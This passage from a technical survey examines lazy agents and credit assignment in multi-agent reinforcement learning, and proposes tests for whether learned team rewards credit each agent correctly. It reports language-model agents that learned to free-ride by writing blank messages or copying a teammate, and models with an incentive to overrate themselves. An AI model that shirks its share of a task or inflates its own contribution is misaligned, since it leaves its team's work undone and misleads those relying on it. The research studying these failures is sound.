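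Value decomposition did much better than central control or independent learning, but it didn't always prevent laziness. In the Fetch task, the team scores 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for returning it, and the agents do best by taking turns. When the map had only one corridor, value decomposition with separate networks still produced a lazy agent. When both agents shared one network and received a label for their role, they learned the task perfectly. The published scores are for the whole team, so they don't show how little the lazy agents did.

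Sharing a network probably helps because each agent also benefits from the other's practice. It works less well when the agents' jobs differ. Sharing caused problems on a task where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

### Shares that must sum to one

Some methods give each agent a fixed share of the team's reward, with the shares adding up to one. If robot 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, robot 2's falls to 0.1. Robot 2 then receives 0.1 for carrying a box, minus the full effort penalty of 0.2, so $\Delta$ is −0.1 and the gradient is −0.025.

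Equal shares can have the same effect in a large team. If ten robots carry one box each and split the reward equally, each receives 1.0, or 0.8 after subtracting 0.2 for effort. A robot that stops still receives 0.9 and makes no effort, so it gains 0.1. Every robot has the same incentive, and if they all stop, they all get nothing. With the same deduction for effort, robots gain by stopping in any team of more than five.

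The error comes from dividing the benefit among the robots but not the effort. If the engineer subtracts the effort from the team's reward before splitting it, each robot's $\Delta$ becomes $(1-0.2)/10 = +0.08$, which is small but has the correct sign. IMAP's agent weights also sum to one, but each weight multiplies the agent's whole local reward, so any penalty inside that reward shrinks along with the benefit and the sign doesn't reverse. A separate penalty for leaving the starting policy wouldn't shrink in the same way.

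*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that equal splitting can also prevent idleness among agents that learn individually. In its simplest example, visiting one location earns nothing but makes a reward available at another. An agent without teammates gets no immediate reward for that visit, but an agent in a team can get a share of what a teammate collects. Similarly, if clearing an aisle lets a teammate deliver one more box, the robot that clears it has a $\Delta$ of −0.2 when it trains on its own boxes. With an equal split, $\Delta$ is +0.3 in a team of two and −0.1 in a team of ten. Radke and colleagues likewise conclude that teammates help learning up to a point, after which larger teams do worse than smaller ones.

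The conflict is sharper when an agent's reward is its share of the work. If both robots carry two boxes, each gets 0.5. If robot 2 still carries two but also clears the aisle so that robot 1 can carry four, the team carries six boxes instead of four, but robot 2's reward falls to 0.33.

One way to limit this is to base each agent's reward mainly on the team's shared result and adjust it only slightly for individual credit. In Li and colleagues' method, SEPO, two language models rate themselves and each other, and the ratings are converted into weights that sum to one. A correct final answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the weights can change each model's reward by at most 0.2. A model therefore can't gain by raising its weight if doing so lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. SEPO did better than a fully shared reward in six of 15 comparisons, worse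 in three and equally well in six. Because the models' ratings affect their own rewards, each model has an incentive to overrate itself.

### Matching the remedy to the error

No single remedy works for all of these errors. The table shows robot 2's $\Delta$ under four training signals. The last column uses robot 2's own reward again, after the judge has compared recordings in which only robot 2's behaviour changes.

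| Cause of idleness | Own reward or share | Shared learned total | Difference reward from the learned total | Own reward or share, after new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of (2,0) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Total correct, but robot 1 gets robot 2's credit | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward for standing beside the shelf | −4.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 | +0.8 |
| Clumsy attempts that succeed 10% of the time | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
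| A 10% share of the team's reward | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

If the learned total is wrong, the team needs new comparisons, because dividing the total differently can't correct it. Ordinary training can supply these comparisons if the judge keeps seeing recent behaviour, since robot 2 no longer acts in step with robot 1 once robot 2 stops working. If the total is right, training on it or on difference rewards helps, but new team comparisons don't.

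If robot 2 is clumsy, it needs practice rather than better credit. It could train alone in an empty aisle first, share a network with robot 1, or receive a temporary reward for trying. The language-model judge in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* assumes that teammates will act well, so it can also approve attempts that would otherwise look useless.

Under certain conditions, a separate teacher for each agent can correct both the $(2,0)$ weights and credit that went to the wrong robot. Mu and colleagues prove that adding up the agents' rewards leads to a good joint policy, but their proof assumes that when one agent improves according to its teacher, its teammates together lose less than it gains. This assumption fails if a teacher approves of every trip down the aisle at a success rate of 30%, because robot 2 gains 0.3 boxes per attempt and robot 1 loses 0.7.

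### When a shared reward is enough

An accurate shared reward gives robot 2 the correct average update of +0.20, but its teammates' work adds noise. Suppose ten robots each work half the time, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward. Each attempt gives robot 2 an update with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so it takes about 56 attempts for the average update to be two standard errors above zero. If robot 2 works only 5% of the time, it takes about 360 attempts. Robot 2 may drift into idleness by chance and then be slow to recover, but the reward doesn't favour idling.

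Weak incentives are more serious, because more attempts don't fix them. The heavy box earns the team 1 only if both robots lift. Suppose each robot incurs an effort penalty of 0.2 when it tries. If robot 1 lifts 10% of the time, $\Delta$ for robot 2 is $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$. If robot 2 also lifts 10% of the time, robot 1 has the same incentive and both stop trying, even though the reward is correct and lifting together would leave the team with 0.6 after both penalties.

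Some teams do well with a shared reward. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained two players to shoot aliens in the Atari game Space Invaders. They compared giving each player only its own points with giving both players the sum. Over five random seeds, the team reward had little effect on MAPPO and did not harm independent learners.

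This is good evidence that sharing a reward isn't harmful in itself, but Space Invaders lacks most of the causes of laziness described above. The reward was exact, and the players could move through each other, so a clumsy player couldn't block a good one. There were only two players, who shared a network and could observe the full state of the game. Even so, Lee and colleagues note that a player could receive a large team reward after doing nothing. A team of ten that learns its reward from comparisons is much more vulnerable to laziness.

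### Rest that helps the team

An idle agent is lazy only if its work would have helped. Suppose one box is left in the warehouse and robot 1 is already on its way to collect it. A trip by robot 2 would add nothing and incur a penalty of 0.2, so $\Delta$ is −0.2 and the gradient is −0.05, the same as with the $(2,0)$ weights. But robot 2's stopping loses the team a box only in the $(2,0)$ case, so neither the gradient nor robot 2's inactivity is enough to tell whether it is lazy.

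Sunehag and colleagues designed the Checkers task to require restraint. One player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and loses 10 for each lemon, while the other earns 1 and loses 1. The second player should leave the apples alone and eat the lemons that block its teammate's way. If we judged it by its own points, it would look like a bad teammate, and rewarding it for those points would teach it to eat the apples itself.

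In the Switch task, the agents start at opposite ends of a map and have to swap sides. If they meet in a corridor, one must back out to let the other through. Penalizing an agent for failing to make progress would discourage it from backing out, even when the team needs it to.

### Laziness under sparse rewards

Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Lazy Agents* that laziness is a large part of why teams learn slowly when rewards are rare, as when the only reward is for winning a battle. In their experiments, lazy agents harmed both the search for good behaviour and the use of what the team had already found.

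They divide the state of the environment into an internal and an external part. For the robots, the internal part could be their own positions, and the external part the positions of the boxes. An agent is *fully lazy* if its action has no causal effect on the next external state. To measure this effect, they train a model that predicts the next external state $\hat s^e$ from the current situation and the joint action. The agent's bonus grows with

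$$\left\lVert \hat s^e(\mathbf{a}_{-j}, a_j) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_j| - 1} \sum_{a' \neq a_j} \hat s^e(\mathbf{a}_{-j}, a') \right\rVert^2,$$

which compares the predicted result of agent $j$'s actual action with the average result of its alternatives, while the teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-j}$ stay the same. A second bonus measures the effect of the joint action in a similar way, so that agents also have a reason to act together.

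Liu, Pu and colleagues report the best results at the time on sparse-reward versions of StarCraft and a football simulator. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) later tested the bonus method on StarCraft teams rewarded only for eliminating every enemy. It was the best of the baselines that didn't use a language model, but it did worse than the paper's new method. It also relied on people specifying which parts of the state matter.

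In the two-robot example, a bonus of 0.3 for moving a box would change $\Delta$ under the $(2,0)$ weights from −0.2 to +0.1, so robot 2 would go back to work. But robot 2 would also get +0.1 for each trip on which it carried the same box back and forth. The bonus rewards any effect, useful or not, so it would discourage the second player in Checkers from leaving an apple where it is. Liu, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that laziness may involve more than a lack of effect on the external state.

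The sparse reward in these tests resembles a team preference, since both give one piece of information about a long trajectory. But when a team is trained on preferences, a learned reward model scores every step, so the problem is more often wrong feedback than too little feedback.

### Laziness in teams of language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that turn-taking doesn't protect a team against laziness, even though an empty message makes the next agent's job harder. They studied pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems. A planning agent sets out what to do, a reasoning agent carries out the steps, and both train on whether the final answer is correct. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote blank messages or copied the planner's text.

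The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, while the planner's grew. Both agents used the same network with different instructions, so sharing a network doesn't prevent laziness when the agents have different roles.

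The harm to accuracy was less clear. On MATH500, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems out of 500. Training raised the pair's average over seven benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single model trained alone averaged 55.1%. Adding the second agent therefore seems to have lowered accuracy, even though the pair's average improved with training.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training algorithm, which divides each attempt's signal by its number of turns. If two successful attempts have the same advantage but take two and four turns, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the signal. Lazy exchanges had fewer turns early in training, so the division would favour them.

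This explanation is incomplete. According to the paper, a short failed attempt gets a smaller penalty than a long one, but the paper's own inequality implies a larger penalty. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, and the algorithm subtracts the average score, the two effects cancel.

The experiments still give some support to removing the division. The full method, which also rewards influence and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart, averaged 58.4% on the seven benchmarks. Restoring the division lowered its score on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the influence reward instead lowered it to 45.3%. But influence isn't the same as contribution, since a misleading message can strongly affect what follows. The printed influence formula also gives a lower score to a message that makes the next one more likely, so it probably contains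 a sign error.

Counterfactual credit has had mixed results on the same problem. With a small Qwen model and 40 competition problems, Li and colleagues found that training on a shared reward lowered the number of correct answers from 13 to 8, while counterfactual credit raised it to 14. With a larger Qwen model, the shared reward raised the number from 22 to 23, while counterfactual credit lowered it to 18. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that a shared-reward version of GRPO for cooperating models doesn't directly address free-riding.

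### Evidence from preference-trained teams

The experiments so far in this section all used numerical rewards. Their findings about exploration and effort should also apply to learning from preferences, since those problems arise even when the reward is correct. Errors caused by correlated behaviour or by weights such as $(2,0)$ arise only when a model has to learn the reward, and there is much less direct evidence about how often these errors make agents lazy.

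The most useful evidence comes from the 2026 programming experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which one language model writes a helper function and another writes the main function. The share of solutions in which the main function calls the helper is a rough measure of whether the first agent's work matters:

| Training | Solutions that call the helper (%) | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 50.0 |
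| Shared reward learned from comparisons | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Shared true reward | 37.9 | 71.3 |

Training on the learned reward more than doubled the use of the helper, bringing it slightly above the level reached with the true reward. Learning from comparisons therefore doesn't have to make idleness worse, even when both agents receive the same reward. The main function still didn't use the helper in about 60% of solutions, but the problems were basic and some may not have needed a helper, in which case its idleness was sensible rather than lazy.

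Training on a fixed set of comparisons worked less well. The researchers collected 80 pairs in advance and trained on the 16 with the highest-scoring winners. The trained team passed 46.4% of the tests, fewer than before training. The pass rate doesn't show whether either agent was idle, but the helper's value would have been hard to learn from these data. If the team called the helper as often as it usually did before training, only about six of the 32 solutions in those pairs would have shown the agents working together.

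A reward model fitted to so few examples could give the helper little or no credit. The training also penalises agents for moving away from the original language models, whose solutions rarely used the helper. Together, the low reward and this penalty would keep an idle helper idle. Collecting 80 pairs over four rounds of training instead raised the share of tests passed to 59.7%, as we would expect if the team's newer attempts contained more cooperation for the reward model to learn from. The researchers didn't check how the learned reward responded to the helper, so the cause could be something else.

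## Testing whether the credit is right

Researchers usually check a learned reward by measuring how accurately it predicts preferences in held-out comparisons. For a team, this check can't validate how the reward is divided among the agents. Moving reward from one agent's share to another's leaves the team's total unchanged, so the model predicts every preference as before, however many comparisons the test contains.

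The check is weak even against errors that change the total. Suppose that the two robots that nearly always work in step differ in 20 of 1,000 held-out pairs, where only robot 2 carries an extra box. The true weights $(1,1)$ predict 87.8% of the answers correctly on average. The wrong weights $(2,0)$ predict 87.3%, because they do no better than chance on those 20 pairs. The sampling error on either figure is about one percentage point, so the two models look equally good, even though the $(2,0)$ model gives robot 2 no reward for carrying boxes.

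*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* shows that critics can predict a team's return well and still assign credit very badly. In its simulator, FLARE, eight agents of three types (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire, and researchers can return to any moment and replay it with a different action under the same random events. Four COMA-style critics, trained on a numerical team reward, explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's return. Replays to the end of the episode measured the value of each of an agent's 20 possible actions. The critics' errors in credit were 9 to 16 times as large as the errors from giving every action zero credit. When more replays per action reduced the measurement noise, the ratio rose to between 20 and 42.

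The size of these errors matters less than it seems, because PPO rescales advantages within each batch. The critics' rankings are more worrying, because each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as it had before training. The critics had learned to predict the team's return without learning how the agents' roles differ. A reward model fitted to comparisons is trained on less information than these critics were, so a good fit to the team's preferences is even weaker evidence of correct credit than an accurate prediction of the team's return.

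### Five tests

| Test | What it needs | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out unilateral pairs | New recordings and a judge | For each agent, the predicted probabilities match the judge's answers |
| Replacing one agent | New episodes and a team score | The team loses about as much as the agent's predicted credit |
| Planted agents | Policies of known quality | Stronger agents get more credit than weaker ones in the same role |
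| True individual credit | A simulator that can compute it | Predicted credit agrees in sign, order and relative size |
| Refitting with new seeds | Computation only | Each agent's credit changes little between fits |

### Held-out pairs in which one agent changes

The test pairs should use replacement policies that don't appear in the training pairs. Otherwise the model may pass the test by recognising a weak policy from a habit, such as how it turns at the dock, without valuing the agent's work. Zhang and colleagues recorded expert teams with one weaker member, which could supply such pairs, but they used the recordings for training.

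The test has to compare the model's predicted probabilities with the judge's answers, not just count how often the model picks the winner. If robot 2 carries one more box in recording A, a model that assigns the box a value of 0.1 and a model that assigns it a value of 1 both pick A, but the first gives A a 52% probability of winning and the second gives it 73%.

A match shows that the team's total responds correctly to robot 2. If each robot trains on its own output, we also have to check that robot 2's output rose, because the total would fit the judge's answers equally well if only robot 1's output had risen. Teammates' outputs may also change for good reasons. If robot 2 clears an aisle and robot 1 then carries more boxes, robot 1's output should rise too.

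Unilateral pairs can also miss cooperation, so for the heavy box, some test pairs should have robot 1 lifting in both trajectories and robot 2 trying to lift in only one.

### Replacing an agent

In the second test, researchers run the original team, then run it again with an idle or weaker policy controlling one agent. The fall in the team's return measures the value of that agent's work. If no true return exists, a judge can compare episodes from the two versions, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the judge's choices into a difference in reward.

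The number of episodes needed depends on how much luck affects the returns. Suppose an agent's work is worth 1 and returns have a standard deviation of 4. Measuring the loss with a standard error of a third takes 288 independent episodes of each version. If both versions face the same starting positions and random events, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, 29 episodes of each are enough. In the FLARE experiments, using separate random events for the two replays of a single step made the variance of the measured credit 934 times as large.

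The result also depends on what replaces the agent. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of language models on several tasks, including planning in a Minecraft-based environment. In teams where an orchestrator handed out the work, removing agents concentrated the measured importance on a few of them, because a team can hardly function without its orchestrator. Changing an agent's underlying model but keeping its role spread the importance much more evenly. For checking a training signal, a weaker version of the same policy is usually the better replacement, because training changes an agent gradually rather than deleting it.

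Deleting an agent has another drawback in teams that communicate. *The Trace Is the State* proves that deleting an agent's message changes what later agents read, which can shift the credit of every alternative to that message by the same amount. More runs don't remove this shift. It leaves the ranking of one agent's messages unchanged but can distort comparisons between agents, which are the purpose of this test.

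A small loss may also mean that a teammate can do the same job. In a set of office tasks, Lu and colleagues gave two agents the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain. Removing either from the full team therefore made almost no difference, although each was useful in smaller teams. If replacing one agent causes only a small loss, the next step is to replace it together with any teammate that could cover for it.

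Asking a language model to predict how a team would do without an agent takes fewer resources than running the experiment, but Lu and colleagues found the predictions unreliable. On the Minecraft task, the judge's predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. For teams directed by an orchestrator, every judge's estimates were less accurate than predicting the average score each time. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

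### An audit of three robots

In this invented example, three robots deliver ten boxes per episode. Robot 1 carries six, robot 2 carries four from another aisle, and robot 3 stands beside the shelf. The reward model has a separate output for each robot, and a robot's predicted credit is how much its own output falls when an idle policy replaces its policy. A single scale factor for the whole team converts the outputs into boxes, because a separate factor for each robot would hide the errors the audit is meant to detect. The measured losses come from 100 matched episodes per replacement, with 95% intervals.

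| Robot | Predicted credit (boxes) | Measured loss (boxes) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.1 ± 0.6 | Credit is about right |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.9 ± 0.6 | Credit is far too low, and the robot may learn to idle |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.1 ± 0.6 | Credit is far too high for a robot that contributes almost nothing |

The predicted credits add up to ten boxes, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. Robot 2's credit is 0.1 per box. If the effort penalty for carrying a box is 0.2, training robot 2 on its predicted credit will teach it to stop carrying boxes. The team lost about six boxes without robot 1 and about four without robot 2. Robot 3 replaced none of them, so it isn't a hidden backup for either teammate.

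The same episodes also help choose the remedy. If the model's total for the team falls by about four boxes when robot 2 idles, only the split is wrong, and training every robot on the total would avoid the error. If the total hardly falls, the model needs new comparisons. Robot 3 needs the same check.

Adding up the credits works here because the robots don't depend on each other. For a box that needs two robots, the measured losses add up to two boxes, so even a method that divides one box fairly between them would fail this audit. The audit should instead compare that method's shares with Shapley values from runs in which several agents are idle.

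### Agents of known quality

In the main published test of per-agent credit in a preference-based team, Kou and colleagues compare the learned weights of medium and poor agents with the even share, $1/N$. Their histograms cover the lower-quality datasets of two maps, MMM2 (ten agents, so an even share of 0.1) and *3s5z_vs_3s6z* (eight agents, so 0.125).

The plain network and the LSTM gave many poor agents weights above $1/N$. The weights within a team add up to 1, so if the poor agents average more than $1/N$, the medium ones must average less. The two transformers did better, and the team trained with MAPT's weights was also the best on both maps, which suggests that separating the groups was useful.

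However, the even share is an easy standard to meet. In a team with three medium and seven poor agents, weights of 0.105 for each medium agent and 0.098 for each poor one would put every agent on the correct side of the even share, 0.1, while barely distinguishing medium from poor. Reporting how often a medium agent gets more weight than a poor teammate, along with the average gap, would be more informative. Kou and colleagues report neither figure.

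The test's definition of quality is also a problem. It sorts the saved policies by the *team's* return, so a lazy agent from a successful team would count as good. The test can't detect that a predictor gives free-riders too much credit if the reference ranking does too.

The labels for individuals came from the same sorting, so the predictors were trained on the same standard later used to evaluate them. *Attribution Markets* (2026), which divides credit between planned tasks and the actions people performed, warns that a benchmark is close to circular if its ground truth comes from the same structure the method uses as input. Its experiments set the true shares independently and give each method a noisy version of the evidence, with 15 random seeds at each of three noise levels. This design revealed a sensitivity to noise.

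Researchers could run a similar test on preference-based teams. They would replace one agent's policy with a version that acts at random 30% of the time, measure how much worse the team performs, and then fit the reward model using only team preferences. They should put the weakened policy in different roles in turn, because the model might otherwise learn that a certain type of unit is weak.

### True individual rewards

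Some simulators record a score for each agent, such as the boxes it delivered or the damage it did. That score is not necessarily the agent's contribution, and FLARE shows how much the difference can matter. One of its training signals, the local reward, pays agents for treating ground on or next to the fire. Another, the simulator credit, pays only for the burning that an agent's work prevents in that step. The table gives the burn score, a measure of fire damage:

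| Training signal | Burn score (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| COMA-style learned credit | 27.0 |
| Shared reward | 26.6 |
| Local reward | 24.7 |
| Simulator credit | 20.9 |

Simulator credit beat the local reward with all eight training seeds. The local reward credits two agents for treating the same patch and credits work that saves nothing in that step, so a reward model that matched it perfectly would still assign credit wrongly. Where a simulator allows it, the learned credit should be compared with a difference reward.

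The comparison is consistent with inaccurate credit making teams worse, but doesn't prove it. Half of the policies trained on learned credit got stuck at extreme settings. Even without the limit that caused this, they did slightly worse than policies trained on the shared reward.

The reference can be too noisy to grade methods against. For the one FLARE critic that the researchers tested this way, even 256 replays per action didn't settle the order of an agent's actions. *The Trace Is the State* checks for this problem by splitting the runs into two halves and comparing how they rank the alternatives. For the first message in a chain of two agents, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.64. In a chain of ten, where the first message mattered little, it was 0.01. No method could agree with a reference that unreliable, so a poor score against it would show nothing about the method.

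### Refitting with new seeds

Refitting the reward model to the same comparisons needs no judge and no new episodes, so it makes sense to do it early. If five fits assign credits of 0.4, 3.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 3.8 to robot 2, the comparisons don't determine its share, even if all five models predict the judge's answers equally well.

Five fits are enough to reveal instability this large but not to measure it precisely. If the credits follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one observed in five fits. With 20 fits, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.5 times. Fitting a reward model usually takes far less computation than training a team, so running 20 fits is often practical.

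Credit that stays the same across refits may still be wrong. If two robots always work in step and their weights start out equal, every update changes both weights by the same amount. All the fits will then give the robots equal credit, whether the true weights are $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$. In practice, the FLARE critics gave nearly identical rankings for different agents even before training, so the similarity came from the design of the network. It also helps to refit with a different network design and with a random resample of the judge's answers.

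### How much the published results can show

Most work on preference-based teams reports only the return or the win rate. The main results for Bui and colleagues' O-MAPL and Mu and colleagues' MAGPIE are limited to these measures. Liu and colleagues, who studied teams of language models, added only a measure of how often one agent's program used the other's. By contrast, the tests of IMAP on small tasks checked whether each agent's update would help the team.

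Benchmarks that grade credit directly appeared in 2026. FLARE grades credit for single actions, *The Trace Is the State* grades credit for messages, and Lu and colleagues compare ways of measuring an agent's importance. All three start from a numerical score. No published benchmark appears to test whether a model can recover correct individual credit from comparisons between whole-team trajectories.

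The StarCraft experiments could include a replacement test with little extra work. Researchers can play new battles with one agent's policy changed, so they don't need to return the game to an earlier moment. Kou and colleagues tested each method on 32 battles with each of five seeds. Repeating this while replacing MMM2's ten agents one at a time would take 1,600 battles and no further training. If the team wins about half its battles, this would detect an agent whose replacement lowers the win rate by about 11 percentage points. Detecting smaller drops would take more battles.

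The small number of training runs also limits what the existing results show about credit. Most comparisons rest on three to five runs, and results vary so widely between runs that differences of a few points between methods are often within the noise. The tests also cover a narrow range of teamwork: StarCraft battles, which have a clear winner, and simulated robots, which have a fixed set of joints. Neither resembles the tasks where preferences are most attractive, in which people recognise good teamwork but can't easily define it.

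The labels are also easier than human ones, because scripted teachers apply the same rule to every pair and language models often see a written summary instead of the recording. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which studies single agents, adds random errors to its scripted labels to make them more like people's. But random errors don't imitate the consistent mistake of a person who always watches the busiest robot.

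### Is there a human-labelled dataset?

In January 2025, Bui and colleagues stated that there were no human-labelled preference datasets for multi-agent reinforcement learning. No such dataset comparing whole-team trajectories appears to have been published since. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues still described standard preference datasets for multi-agent collaboration as very limited, and labelled their own pairs with a known reward. Mu and colleagues used automated rules as teachers.

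*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) provides the closest new dataset. Eight software engineers spent four weeks producing 57,239 preference pairs about the decisions of simulated characters. Each pair concerns one character's choice at one moment, and the characters have personal goals, so there is no team result to divide. Only one person labelled each decision, so the data can't be used to measure how often two people would agree.

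Single-agent research has had human labels for years. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses existing datasets in which experts compared recordings of simulated robots according to written criteria. Each dataset contains only 100 or 500 pairs of recordings, and each recording lasts 100 time steps. A dataset for testing credit in teams could be just as small. With ten agents, 500 pairs would allow 50 unilateral comparisons per agent, and one person could label them all in a little over four hours at 30 seconds per pair. If two more people labeled the same pairs, the results would also show how often human judges agree about an agent's effect on the team.
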